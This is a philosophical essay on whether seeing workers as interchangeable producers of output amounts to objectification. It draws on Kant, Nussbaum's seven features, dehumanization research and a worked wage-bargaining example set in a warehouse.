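# Objectification of people as replaceable producers of output, and whether seeing people this way leads to using them

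## Objectification, dehumanization and the idea of using a person

To objectify a person is to see or treat them as a thing. Most writing on the subject is about sex, especially how men look at and treat women, but philosophers and psychologists also apply the word to work. An employer may come to see a person as a system that turns inputs, such as wages and instructions, into output, and that could be replaced by any other system with the same output. The output view of a person is seeing them only in this way.

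A manager in a large warehouse might know the packers only from a screen that lists each packer's number and how many units they pack per hour. When a packer's rate falls below target, the manager sends a warning. If it stays low, the manager lets the packer go and asks a staffing firm for another. The manager has no ill will toward any of them. But when packer 214's rate drops in March, the manager knows the rate to one decimal place and doesn't know that she hurt her wrist.

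Most people will feel that something is wrong here, but they may object to different things. One objection is that the manager has a false picture of the packers. A representational bias is a systematic error in how someone pictures people, such as seeing them as feeling less, or differing less from one another, than they do. Another objection is to the manager's conduct. If packer 214 had a right to sick leave and got a warning instead, that is practical mistreatment, which is conduct that gives a person less than they are due, whatever the agent thinks of them. A manager who knew all about the packer's wrist could have sent the same warning.

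Another complaint is that a manager who never thinks about the packers' pain will eventually set a rate that causes it. This causal claim could be false even if the other complaints are fair. Labour law, a union or habit may keep the manager's conduct decent even if he or she has a crude picture of the packers. Head office may also demand a pace that leads a manager with an accurate and sympathetic picture to drive them hard.

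The word "only" is essential to the definition of the output view. Labour economists often assume that workers of similar skill are perfect substitutes for one another. In *Workplace objectification* (2025), a review of psychological research, Zhang, Wisse and Lord take this as a sign that objectification has roots in economics. That inference seems too quick. An economist who makes this assumption ignores nearly everything about the workers for the sake of a calculation, and can consider it all again afterwards. The warehouse manager holds the output view if he or she never considers anything about the workers except their rate.

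### Using people and merely using them

The terms philosophers usually use to criticize how people treat others come from Immanuel Kant. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes things, which have worth only relative to what somebody wants, from persons, who are rational beings. A person's existence is an end in itself, one "for which no other can be substituted", so nobody may replace it with some further purpose that the person merely serves. Kant's practical rule, known as the formula of humanity, is to treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, always as an end and "never as means only". To use someone without respecting them as an end is to treat them as a mere means.

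The formula does not forbid using people, which everyone does daily. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives everyday examples such as a passenger who uses a bus driver to get across town and a waiter who uses customers to earn tips. *The Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, an online college textbook from CCCOnline, describes a taxi driver who freely chose the job. A passenger who asks for a ride to the airport uses the driver as a means but also respects the driver's choice. A passenger who gets the same ride by holding a gun to the driver's head uses the driver solely as a means. The driver is equally useful on both trips, so usefulness does not explain why the second is wrong.

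It is harder to say what makes using a person wrong. In Kant's example, a borrower promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. The lender cannot agree to this plan, because it works only if the lender does not know about it. Some philosophers conclude that a person is a mere means when they could not share the user's end, that is, could not choose to pursue it themselves. Onora O'Neill's version is based on consent, since deception and force both take away a person's chance to stop the use by refusing. But a collapsed jogger also has no chance to refuse resuscitation, and nobody thinks a passer-by who gives it does wrong.

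Even actual consent does not always show that a person isn't merely being used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who cannot afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts it, and he has not threatened to make her worse off than she already was, but many people would still say he is just using her. This is exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone, often through their weak bargaining position. Packer 214 signed a contract, as the taxi driver in effect does with each fare. Her signature is weaker evidence that she isn't merely being used if the terms took unfair advantage of her, which would be easier to do if she had few other good jobs to choose from.

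Derek Parfit read "merely as a means" as describing an attitude in which we regard someone as a tool, ignore their well-being and moral claims, and would treat them in whatever way suited our aims. He imagined a gangster who sees a barista this way and buys a coffee from her. On this reading, the gangster treats her merely as a means but does nothing wrong. Kant's borrower may be the reverse case. He might care enough about the lender to hold off if the loss meant bankruptcy, but he still treats the lender merely as a means in Kant's sense. Knowing that the manager thinks of the packers as tools is therefore not enough to tell whether the manager wrongs them. Attitudes still mattered to Kant, who held that a person can wrong another by showing contempt, without using them for anything.

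### From feminist theory to the factory

Kant applied these ideas to sex in his lectures on ethics, where he claimed that sexual desire outside monogamous marriage turns the loved person into an object of appetite, which the lover afterwards throws away like a lemon sucked dry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, the feminist writers Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin adopted much of this account in their work against pornography, though not Kant's faith in marriage as the remedy. They argued that men's consumption of pornography creates and sustains an unequal society in which women as a group exist for men's use. Dworkin wrote that objectification leaves a human being "turned into a thing or commodity, bought and sold". Both denied that a woman's agreement makes such use permissible, and MacKinnon wrote that money in the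 pornography industry "provides the cover of consent".

That remark could come from a critic of wage labour, because MacKinnon modelled her theory partly on Marxism. *Is Feminism Yet a Theory of the Kind That Marxism Is?* (2017) describes how she wanted sexuality to hold the place in her theory that work holds in Marxism. Marx had described an economy that values people by their labour and makes their other qualities irrelevant. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum observed in *Objectification* (1995) that the word, once a fairly technical term of feminist theory, had passed into many people's daily lives. She drew on feminism, Marx's analysis of capitalism and writing about slavery. Her list of seven ways of treating a person as a thing includes treating them as a tool and as interchangeable with other objects, and it applies to warehouse work as readily as to magazine images.

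Baldissarri, Andrighetto and Volpato (2022), in *The longstanding view of workers as objects*, observe that objectification has pervaded work throughout history, but social psychologists have only recently begun to study it there. The same three researchers had extended a line of research on gender to factory workers in *(Still) Modern Times* (2017). Zhang and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2023 and found 78 studies that met their criteria, all but three of them quantitative. Researchers have not agreed on one meaning of "objectification", and philosophers still dispute whether it is fundamentally a way of thinking or a way of acting.

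### Like animals and like machines

Many of those studies borrow their measures from research on dehumanization, which means regarding or treating someone as less than human. The psychologist Nick Haslam noticed that earlier writers seldom explained what "human" meant, and his *Dehumanization* (2006) separates two meanings. The first covers traits that seem to set humans apart from animals, such as self-control, civility, moral sensibility and higher thought. The second covers traits that people see as central to human nature, whether or not animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own.

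Animalistic dehumanization means denying someone the traits that set humans apart from other animals, as propagandists did when they likened the Tutsis of Rwanda to vermin. The typical feelings are disgust and contempt. Mechanistic dehumanization means denying someone the traits of human nature, so that they come to look cold, rigid, passive, shallow and interchangeable. Haslam's examples include hospital patients whom staff process efficiently, by standard procedure, with little regard for the patients' feelings. The typical feeling here is indifference, which the warehouse manager also feels.

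In an early test of the distinction, Loughnan and Haslam measured how readily people associate social groups with animals and with automata. Participants linked artists more with animals than with automata, and businesspeople more with automata. Businesspeople are not generally despised, so people seem able to see others as machine-like without looking down on them.

Researchers disagree about how far such measures can be trusted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), Florence Enock and colleagues found that people attribute pleasant, sociable traits to their own group and antisocial ones to other groups, whether or not the traits are distinctively human. If that is right, a low score for humanity may sometimes reflect only dislike of the group.

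Mechanistic dehumanization also differs from objectification at work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference is that objectification involves using the person. Someone can see a stranger on a train as robotic and want nothing from him, whereas an employer who objectifies a packer wants her output.

### Agency without experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) helps specify what the output view leaves out. It examined what people mean when they say that something has a mind. The study used thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to find which of eighteen capacities rose and fell together across the characters.

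The capacities fell into two groups. Eleven made up what Gray and colleagues called experience, the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy, pride and personality. The other seven made up agency, the capacity to plan and act: self-control, memory, planning, communication, thought, morality and the recognition of emotion. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. Bownds (2011), in *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology*, quotes a later paper by Wegner and co-workers that groups robots with gods, on the agency side, and describes animals and children as having mainly experience.

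The manager has to assume that packer 214 can understand an instruction, remember where things are, plan the order of her work and keep herself at it. A warning makes sense only if she can read it and act on it. These abilities are what Gray and colleagues call agency. The rate does not depend on whether the work hurts, bores or frightens her. Someone who takes the output view therefore sees a worker's mind as rather like the one people ascribe to a robot.

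This might matter morally, because people seem to use the two dimensions for different moral judgments. Gray and colleagues also asked people which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and which they would find more painful to harm. Judgments about punishment correlated strongly with agency (0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while reluctance to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). If the same pattern held in the warehouse, the manager would readily blame packer 214 for a low rate and be slow to worry about what a high one does to her. This is a guess, because the correlations were calculated across thirteen characters, including a frog and God, who differ far more than two adults in the same building do.

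Leaving experience out is also different from denying it. The manager would surely say yes if asked whether packers feel pain. If so, the manager has no false belief about their pain, and the fault, if there is one, is never taking a true belief into account.

Haslam uses the word "agency" differently. In his account, people whom others picture as machines seem to lack individual agency, because their behaviour seems to have causes but not to come from a will of their own. A packer can be very good at carrying out a plan she had no part in choosing. Someone who takes the output view can recognise her skill and self-control, but not purposes of hers that the warehouse does not share.

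Real observers may credit workers with less than this. Zhang and colleagues define workplace objectification as reducing people to tools without agency or experience, and some evidence fits that definition. *Working objectification and the role of alienation* (Baldissarri, Valtorta and colleagues, 2017) describes workers at a machine who follow its rhythm and come to look like extensions of it, unable to decide anything for themselves. *Workers as objects* (Valtorta, 2017) reports that participants saw a factory worker as having less agency and experience than an artisan. Participants could rate the worker below the artisan without denying the worker agency or experience altogether, and an employer who thought the packers had no agency would have no reason to send them warnings. But the finding does mean that someone who gives a worker a low agency rating in the experiments may still hold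 the output view.

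## Nussbaum's seven ways of treating a person as a thing

Whether the warehouse manager objectifies the packers depends on what "objectify" means. When Nussbaum took up the question, writers were using the word in ways that seemed to conflict. MacKinnon and Dworkin made opposition to objectification central to feminism. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had generally supported MacKinnon's critique, but he wrote that objectification might be defensible as a "wonderful" part of sexual life, at least between equals who respect each other. Nussbaum suspected that the confusion arose because nobody had spelled out the concept.

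On her definition, to objectify is to treat as an object something that is really a human being. Using a pen as a pen is therefore not objectification. She listed seven ways in which people commonly treat things and might also treat a person:

- Instrumentality: treating someone as a tool for one's own purposes.
- Denial of autonomy: treating someone as lacking self-determination.
- Inertness: treating someone as lacking agency, and perhaps activity as well.
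- Fungibility: treating someone as interchangeable with others of the same type, or with things of other types.
- Violability: treating someone as having no boundaries that matter, so that it is all right to break them, smash them or break into them.
- Ownership: treating someone as a thing that another person owns and can buy or sell.
- Denial of subjectivity: treating someone as a thing whose experience and feelings, if it has any, one need not take into account.

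Denial of autonomy and denial of subjectivity stand out because people rarely discuss the autonomy or feelings of a mere thing. Nussbaum concluded that objectification is at least as much about what people fail to give a person as about what they do to that person.

Nussbaum declined to say how many of the seven features objectification requires, because she thought ordinary usage was too unclear to settle the question. People sometimes use the word when only one feature is present, but more often there are several.

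### Pens, paintings and word processors

It would be easy to assume that the seven features come as a package. Nussbaum tested this on ordinary objects.

A ballpoint pen is treated in nearly all seven ways. Its owner uses it as a tool, credits it with no will or feelings, and will readily replace it with another pen or a word processor. The possible exception is violability, since snapping a pen in half seems wasteful, though hardly a grave wrong. A Monet painting also has an owner and lacks autonomy, activity and feelings. But no other painting can replace it, its surface is precious, and it is doubtful that the people who enjoy it treat it simply as a tool.

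So a thing can lack autonomy without being a mere tool, or have an owner without being replaceable. Owners of pets and house plants don't usually think of them as just tools. People feel no need to consider the Grand Canyon's feelings, but they don't think of it as someone's property either. Few people would smash a pen just because they had a spare, although the things they feel free to smash are usually replaceable.

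The word processor is the most useful of these examples for thinking about work, because it shows that a person can be treated as a tool without being treated as inert. Unlike most objects, Nussbaum's word processor did things, which is what made it a good tool. Likewise, someone who values a person only for what they do has no reason to deny that the person is active.

Nussbaum's own tests suggest that a few of the seven features may imply others, although she says early in her article that none does. She thinks that treating something as a tool may well imply treating it as lacking autonomy, and that treating it as property probably does. She also thinks that someone who treats a thing as autonomous very likely can't hold that its feelings need no attention.

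All these near-implications involve autonomy, so Nussbaum calls it the most "exigent", or demanding, notion on the list. Treating something as autonomous seems to rule out treating it as a tool, as inert, as property or as a thing whose feelings don't count. Only fungibility seems clearly compatible with autonomy, and only if one autonomous agent replaces another. For example, a court does not mind which twelve citizens serve on a jury, but it relies on each to decide independently. Nussbaum adds that violability may also be compatible with autonomy if the defenders of consensual sadomasochism are right.

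Instrumentality is the most morally demanding of the seven notions. We may treat a Monet, a pet or a small child as lacking autonomy, but it would be wrong to treat any of them merely or primarily as a tool. Yet deciding not to treat something as a mere tool implies little about how else we should treat it. Someone can value every piece in a set of silver cutlery for its own sake and still regard the forks as interchangeable. Nussbaum leaves open whether respecting adults as ends requires recognising their autonomy, activity and feelings.

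Nussbaum's claim that treating someone as autonomous rules out treating them as a tool is plausible only if she means a mere tool. A taxi passenger uses the driver as a tool while respecting the driver's choices. Papadaki (2012), in *Understanding Objectification*, observes that Nussbaum uses "instrumentality" both for treating a person as a tool and for treating them as a mere tool, which Papadaki calls "extreme instrumentality", and often leaves the reader to guess which she means.

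### Children, workers and slaves

Nussbaum then applied the list beyond sexual relationships, to how parents treat young children, how capitalists treat workers in Marx's account, and how owners treat slaves. The table gives her judgments on whether each relationship involves each of the seven ways.

| Feature | Young child | Marx's worker | Slave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Varies with time and place | Yes, though some awareness of the worker's humanity lingers | Yes, the institution makes the slave a mere tool |
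| Denial of autonomy | Almost always | Yes, and crucial to the account | Yes, ownership entails it |
| Inertness | Rarely | No, the worker's value lies in activity | No |
| Fungibility | Varies with time and place | Yes, with other able-bodied workers and at times with machines | Not necessarily, but seeing only a body that performs a task makes the slave replaceable |
| Violability | No, nearly everyone condemns battery and abuse | Not officially, though poor living conditions wear down health | Not necessarily, and laws may forbid abuse |
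| Ownership | In some respects | Not exactly, though the worker loses the product | Yes, by definition |
| Denial of subjectivity | Varies with time and place | Yes | Not always |

Denying someone's autonomy need not involve treating them in the other ways on Nussbaum's list. Parents make nearly all of a small child's decisions, and few people object. But modern Americans would think it seriously wrong to treat the child as a tool, as replaceable or as having feelings that don't count. People in other times and places have not always agreed. Nussbaum also mentions that parents who love a child unconditionally may in a sense disregard the qualities that distinguish the child from others. This resembles fungibility, but many people would think it a good thing about the parents' love.

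Marx's worker is the closest match to the output view. The capitalist uses the worker as a tool, shows little concern for how the work feels, and will replace the worker with any other able-bodied person or sometimes with a machine. But the capitalist can't treat the worker as inert, because the wages pay for activity. Similarly, packer 214's manager needs her to keep moving all day, but might readily replace her with a packing robot.

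Marx's account of workers only partly matches the output view. On Nussbaum's reading, Marx seems to grant that capitalists keep some awareness that workers are human, whereas someone who held the output view completely would have none. He also describes losses that the output view doesn't involve. Workers lose control over the activity through which people define themselves, which Nussbaum calls a spiritual violation, and they lose what was most their own, the product of their work. For example, a client might see a freelance translator only as a source of translated pages, and be ready to replace her tomorrow, even though she controls her own working life.

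Nussbaum says that workers' bodies have at least nominal protection, but that a gradual loss of health may itself be a slow kind of violation. The harm to Packer 214's wrist would be a faster one.

Nussbaum sets aside whether Marx was right about capitalism. Her analysis describes what treating workers as things would involve, but does not estimate how many employers do it. She also suspects that Marx understated the difference between a worker, who has a contract and has given at least some kind of consent, and a slave, who has given none.

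### How using someone could lead to ignoring them

Slavery is harder to analyse than wage labour. Nussbaum thinks that owning a person always means treating them as a mere tool, although a pet's owner need not regard the pet that way. She suggests this is because people can value a plant for its own sake without crediting it with autonomy, but valuing an adult human being for their own sake requires recognising their autonomy, which is incompatible with owning them. Aristotle, who called the slave "an animate tool", allowed that an owner could be friends with a slave as a human being, though not as a slave.

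Slavery does not require owners to ignore what slaves feel. An owner may imagine that slaves have minds well suited to their lot, or think about their pain with limited sympathy. But Nussbaum writes that deciding to treat a person as a mere tool "leads rather naturally to a failure of imagination". The owner easily stops asking how a slave will feel about what he does, what she wants, and how it will affect her chances of getting it. It also becomes hard for him to say why he shouldn't beat her, except that a damaged tool works less well. Nussbaum thinks the decision to use her tends to have these effects, although it doesn't logically entail them.

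This claim is psychological, and Nussbaum supports it mainly by describing how naturally one attitude leads to the next. Historians disagree even about how slaveholders saw the people they owned. Nussbaum also notes an exception, since some ways of using people require close attention to their feelings. For example, a call-centre manager who needs staff to sound cheerful has good reason to follow their moods.

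The argument is therefore strongest where feelings don't affect the result. As long as packer 214 keeps up her rate, a manager who sees her as a tool gains nothing by asking about her wrist. Once her wrist slows her down, the manager has a selfish reason to ask, but even that reason disappears if it is cheaper to replace her through the staffing firm.

Not all use of people carries this risk. In an example Nussbaum owes to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, she lies on a bed with her lover and uses his stomach as a pillow. She sees nothing wrong with this if he consents (or is asleep and she has good reason to think he wouldn't mind), if it causes him no pain, and if she generally treats him as more than a pillow. She concludes that the problem is treating someone primarily or merely as an instrument. In a footnote, she also proposes judging the use by how far it stops him from doing things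 that matter to his well-being, such as getting up to eat, sleeping, walking around or reading a book.

A packing shift stops a person from doing most of these things for eight or ten hours, so employing someone to pack needs more justification than using a lover as a pillow. Packer 214's contract and wages are part of that justification. But it is hard to say where the manager treats her as more than a packer, since they deal with each other only through the screen. If anything in the warehouse corresponds to the lovers' wider relationship, it is probably something like her right to sick leave.

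Nussbaum writes that "in the matter of objectification, context is everything." In one of her examples, a woman is about to travel to an important interview when a man tells her that she needn't go and could just send some pictures. If he is an acquaintance, the remark is almost certainly offensive, because it suggests that her accomplishments don't count. A lover who deeply respects her might mean it as a compliment, or as a way of saying that he wishes she would stay. But from a lover who regularly belittles her work, the remark is much worse than it would be from a stranger.

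### *The Golden Bowl*

Nussbaum's fullest example of objectification is the end of Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* (1904). Adam Verver, a rich American collector, and his daughter Maggie look round a room full of fine things. Their eyes move from the pictures and cabinets to Adam's wife, Charlotte, and Maggie's husband, the Prince, who sit talking at tea. Charlotte and the Prince fit into the scene as "human furniture", and Adam remarks that Maggie has some good things.

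Nobody in this scene is violent or even raises their voice. Yet judging by the characters' conduct, Nussbaum found it the most sinister of the six passages in her article, which include one of violent pornography. She finds every feature on her list in it except physical violability. Adam and Maggie assert a right to the permanent use of two elegant people, one of whom will soon be "buried" in the museum in America. Nussbaum writes that to appreciate them as antiques is to excuse oneself from asking whether they are in pain.

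Fungibility is surprising here, because a Monet was Nussbaum's example of something irreplaceable. But early in the novel, Maggie tells the Prince that he is a rarity, perhaps not unique, but with very few others like him. She prizes him as a fine specimen of a kind, which Nussbaum says neglects his uniqueness as a person. Someone can therefore be highly valued and still be objectified. For example, a company might pay a brilliant engineer a fortune and still be interested only in what he produces.

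The scene also bears on where objectification comes from. Kant, MacKinnon and Dworkin all traced it to sexual desire, whether they thought that desire harmful by nature or by upbringing. Adam and Maggie learned their attitude by being rich collectors, in a world where everything has a price and wealth is the only end. Nussbaum ends her article by granting that we don't know how central sexual desire is compared with economic norms and motives. A novel can't settle that, since James could give his characters whatever motives he liked, but this one makes it harder to assume that objectification at work derives from sexual objectification.

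### What Nussbaum thinks is always wrong

Nussbaum concludes, in agreement with Kant, MacKinnon and Dworkin, that treating human beings as tools for another's purposes "is always morally problematic", and that outside a larger context of regard for their humanity it is "a central form of the morally objectionable". She thinks no other feature on the list is always objectionable.

This seems to conflict with her pillow example, which she described as perfectly innocent. She could mean that any use of a person needs a suitable context to be acceptable, or that using a person as a mere tool is always wrong. Papadaki takes the second reading, but both fit Kant's formula, which forbids only mere use.

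Whether the other features are objectionable depends on circumstances. Denying an adult's autonomy or subjectivity is objectionable when it lasts throughout a relationship, but it can be all right, or even wonderful, as a phase between people who respect each other. Treating a person as passive or inert may sometimes be fine, and crossing a person's emotional boundaries, or some physical ones, can be a valuable part of sex. Nussbaum says little about ownership in her conclusion, except to link it with instrumental use and fungibility under the name of commodification. If she is right that owning an adult always makes them a mere tool, then full ownership must always be wrong too.

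Her verdict on fungibility is the most relevant to the packers. She writes that treating people as interchangeable is suspect when they come from a group that others have often treated as commodities, tools or prizes. Between social equals these problems disappear, though others may arise. A manager and a packer are not equals at work, so this exception does not obviously cover them.

Nussbaum explained how fungibility relates to instrumentality while discussing the philosopher Richard Mohr. Mohr had defended anonymous sex among gay men as democratic, because men who treat each other as interchangeable ignore distinctions of class and rank. Nussbaum saw some truth in this, since democratic thinkers from Rousseau to Walt Whitman have stressed that all citizens have similar bodies, subject to similar accidents. But she worried that someone who knows nothing of another person's history has only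 superficial features to respond to, and may end up just using the other's body. She did not think this refuted Mohr, because the connection between fungibility and instrumentality "is loose and causal, rather than conceptual".

If the connection were conceptual, it would hold by definition, just as every bachelor is unmarried. The silver forks are a counterexample, since their owner thinks each one is precious but exchangeable. Papadaki gives a counterexample in the other direction, in which an employer regards her cook as a mere instrument but doesn't want to replace him because his cooking is so good.

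A causal connection means only that treating people as interchangeable makes treating them as tools more likely. Nussbaum's worry about Mohr suggests how this might happen, since people who see others as interchangeable have little reason to learn about them as individuals. The warehouse manager's screen has a similar effect because it shows nothing that distinguishes packer 214 from anyone else with the same rate. The connection can be strong in one workplace and absent in another.

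### Whether the list is too short or too long

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rae Langton added three features to Nussbaum's list in 2009. Reduction to body means identifying a person with their body or its parts. Reduction to appearance means treating them mainly as something to look at or perceive with the other senses. Silencing means treating them as if they could not speak.

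The manager may never have seen packer 214, so appearance has little to do with her case. Silencing fits better, because the screen shows her rate but gives her no way to explain it, and the warning includes no question about it.

In *After Objectification*, Vince (2024) defines objectification in terms of Langton's two kinds of reduction. A person objectifies someone by treating them as little more than a body or an appearance, or just by putting one of these in the foreground. Vince regards using the person as extremely common in objectification but not necessary to it. This definition makes sense for advertisements and catcalls, the kind of case Vince has in mind. In the warehouse, it would oddly imply that a manager who knows people only as numbers does not objectify them, while one who walks the floor and notices who has strong arms perhaps does. Nussbaum's list is therefore the better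 guide to objectification at work.

Others have complained that her list is too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papadaki argued in 2010 that if using someone as a tool in any way is enough to objectify them, then we objectify nearly everyone we deal with, and even ourselves when we cook our own dinner. Nussbaum said that a single feature is only sometimes enough, but Papadaki replied that she gives too little guidance on when it is. Papadaki also feared that thinking of objectification as often harmless would weaken the fight against its harmful forms.

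The philosopher Leslie Green's view of use strengthens this objection. Green thinks that we must treat others as instruments, because we need their skills and their company. He thinks that people who are old, severely disabled or long unemployed fear above all that they are no longer of use to anyone. If all use counted as objectification, objectification would be something people miss when they lose it.

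Raja Halwani proposes a narrower definition that counts only treatment or behaviour as objectification, not merely regarding someone in a certain way. He would also say that Nussbaum's benign cases are not objectification. This definition is tidier, but it leaves no name for the attitude of a manager who thinks of the packers as machines and treats them impeccably. Anyone who wants to know whether such an attitude leads to bad treatment needs a word for it.

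Vince counts the benign cases as objectification but rejects the inference from "this objectifies someone" to "this harms someone". In the sexual cases Vince discusses, the harm comes from a lack of consent, from oppression, or from the spread of sexual images into places unrelated to sex. This answers Papadaki's fear fairly well, since people can still fight those harms whatever they call them. It is a weaker answer to her complaint about guidance. The output view avoids the worst of that problem, because hardly anyone sees every taxi driver as nothing but replaceable output.

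Nancy Bauer doubts that any list could succeed. She thinks people who share a feminist outlook will recognize sexual objectification when they see it, and that no set of criteria will identify it for people who don't share that outlook. She may be right about a term that already has a settled place in a political movement. But people disagree about whether anything is wrong in a warehouse, and they can at least use the list to say which features they see there.

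Statman (2025), in *Sexual Objectification and Two Notions of Denial*, objects that the word "denial" in Nussbaum's list has two meanings. It can mean believing or saying that something is false, as when a suspect denies an allegation, or withholding something, as when a border guard denies a traveller entry. Statman finds both meanings in Nussbaum's examples. Denying a slave's or a child's autonomy means restricting what they can do, while denying a pen's autonomy just means believing, correctly, that it has none.

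Statman then argues that neither meaning fits a man who stares at a woman, because he doesn't believe she lacks a will of her own, and his stare doesn't deprive her of one. But Nussbaum's definitions are about treating someone as lacking autonomy or feelings, which doesn't require believing that they lack them. Hotel staff, for example, can treat a guest like a queen without believing she is royalty.

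The objection counts against the word "denial" more than against Nussbaum's idea. She defined denial of subjectivity as treating a person's feelings as something one need not take into account, and a manager can do that while knowing that packers feel pain. Statman agrees that people may unjustly ignore each other's feelings, and thinks only that "denial" is too strong a word for it. Still, when reading the table, it helps to distinguish ignoring feelings from believing they don't exist. Marx's worker loses control over the work, and a capitalist could take that away without holding any false belief about the worker's mind.

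### Whether using people is worse than the rest

Nussbaum singled out instrumentality, or using people as mere tools, because it denies their status as ends in themselves and tends to lead to the other kinds of objectification. Papadaki accepts both points but denies that either makes instrumentality special.

Papadaki thinks Nussbaum compared unlike things. Nussbaum compared people whom others use as nothing but tools, such as Charlotte and the Prince, with lovers who give up their autonomy for a while within a relationship of mutual respect, so use predictably came out worse. Papadaki proposes comparing each feature in its extreme form, and argues that every one of them then denies a person's humanity. Someone who regards a woman as having no self-determination at all fails to acknowledge her rational nature. Someone who regards her as property, or as something that anyone else could replace,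 gives her only the relative worth of a thing.

Papadaki's example of the post office is a problem for this argument. When she goes there, she sees the clerks as completely interchangeable and cares only that one of them helps her, and she finds nothing wrong with this. She suggests that people who object to interchangeability in pornography may be relying on Kant's idea that sex is special, and that others might regard both cases as harmless.

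Another explanation, which Nussbaum could give in reply, is that treating people as interchangeable is an insult only when it comes with treating them as mere tools. A customer who doesn't care which clerk posts her parcel would presumably still be alarmed if one of them collapsed. She treats the clerks as interchangeable for that purpose and respects them as people in every other way. On this view, extreme fungibility is wrong because that respect is missing, which is also what Nussbaum found wrong with treating people as mere tools.

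That reply won't work for every feature. Papadaki also describes a person who completely denies her friend's autonomy out of concern for his safety. She doesn't want to use him for anything, so her fault can't be that she treats him as a tool. Yet most people would think she wronged him if she really ran his whole life. This suggests Papadaki is right to warn against reducing all the wrongs of objectification to use.

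Papadaki answers the point about consequences with examples. A kind slave master may use a slave as a mere tool and still let him make some of his own decisions. The artist Yves Klein treated models as inert "living paint brushes", covering them in paint and dragging them across canvases, but most people who use others as tools need them to be active. Extreme instrumentality can therefore lead to the other features, but it doesn't have to.

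The same is true of denying autonomy. A man who treats his partner as having no will of her own is very likely to ignore her feelings too, and little would stop him from using her if he wanted to. Ownership can also come first, as with the modern slaves in Mauritania whom Papadaki mentions. Their masters can use them as tools and deny their autonomy because custom still treats them as property.

These cases show that several ways of treating a person as a thing can lead to worse treatment, but not that each is equally likely to. Papadaki's examples would still be valid if using people as mere tools led to indifference nine times out of ten and controlling them for their own good did so only once in ten. Nussbaum claimed only that use leads to further abuse "rather naturally", not that it always does, so a single kind slave master would not refute her. Testing her claim requires observing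 how people who use others go on to treat them.

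## Interchangeable workers and the power to exploit them

An employer who can easily replace a worker has power over her whether or not he thinks of her as a tool. Nussbaum lists fungibility as a way of treating people as objects, but how easily one worker can replace another is also a fact about the labour market.

Calling packer 214 replaceable could mean that someone else could fill her role, which is true of almost every job. It could also mean that someone else could match her output, or that nothing would be lost if someone else took her place.

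Someone else could probably do a packer's job just as well, and saying so need not insult her. Most people know this about their own jobs. Being replaceable is often a relief, because a packer with a capable stand-in can take a holiday, stay home with flu or resign without causing a crisis, while the only doctor on a small island cannot.

The claim that there would be no loss is different. Suppose an accident kills packer 214 in the morning, and by noon the staffing firm sends someone equally fast. The warehouse's output hardly changes, but it would be a terrible mistake to conclude that nothing was lost. Even if she only loses her job, the claim is true of the company's accounts at most, because she loses her wages and her friends on the shift lose their time with her.

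### Price and dignity

Kant's *Groundwork* describes this mistake in terms of price and dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something above all price has no equivalent and has what Kant calls dignity. He thought that human beings have dignity because they are capable of morality, but that skill and diligence in work have a market price. Kant could therefore accept paying a packer for her speed, or hiring another packer who is just as fast. The mistake is to treat the price of her work as her worth as a person.

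Kant thought that everyone has dignity, which raises the question of why people of equal worth aren't interchangeable, like two ten-pound notes. The philosopher J. David Velleman answers in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) that dignity calls for a response that excludes comparison. On Velleman's view, someone who compares two people to see whether one would make up for the loss of the other is already treating their worth as a price. People therefore don't need unusual qualities to be irreplaceable.

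Christopher Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004), explains irreplaceability by history instead. A perfect copy of a lost wedding ring would not make up for the loss, because the copy wasn't at the wedding. Similarly, people who love someone are attached to the particular person with whom they share a past, so an exact duplicate would not make up for losing that person.

Grau's account explains why colleagues miss a packer who has left after ten years. It applies less to one who started on Monday and has no history with her colleagues. Velleman's account covers her too, even if the manager isn't fond of her. He regards respect as the required minimum response to a person's dignity and love as an optional one. For the manager, respect might mean recognising that hiring an equally good packer does not fulfil the warehouse's obligations to the last one.

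### Interchangeability as fairness

People sometimes treat others as interchangeable to be fair to them. Many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the panel can hear the players but not see them. Some employers remove names and photographs from job applications. Rules work similarly, since if every packer gets ten days of sick leave, it doesn't matter whom the manager likes. A manager who saw each packer as a unique individual, and let that guide every decision, might give the best shifts to his friends.

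The orchestra's screen and the warehouse manager's screen both reduce a person to a performance. But the panel hides the player's face because it should not affect the decision, whereas Packer 214's wrist should affect whether she gets a warning. Treating packers equally under a sick-leave rule requires the manager to find out who is sick. So fairness is a reason to ignore irrelevant differences between people, but the output view ignores relevant ones too. Blind procedures can also go too far. A gap in an employment history looks the same whether the applicant was ill or idle, and an employer who refuses to hear explanations will treat some people unfairly.

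### How replaceability lowers a wage

Suppose a worker's output is worth 100 a day, after the cost of materials, and she could earn 60 elsewhere. If nobody else can do the job, the employer makes nothing when she leaves. Together they are therefore 40 better off if they agree on a wage than if she leaves. If they split this gain evenly, her wage is 60 plus 20, or 80.

Now suppose that an equally good substitute will work for 60 and costs 10 a day to bring in. Without the original worker, the employer can make 100 minus 60 minus 10, or 30. Keeping her is worth only 10 more than replacing her, so an even split gives her 60 plus 5, or 65. If replacing her costs nothing, there is no gain to split, and her wage is 60.

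| Employer's alternative | Employer makes without her | Gain to split | Her wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Substitute at 60, plus 10 to bring in | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Substitute at 60, free to bring in | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

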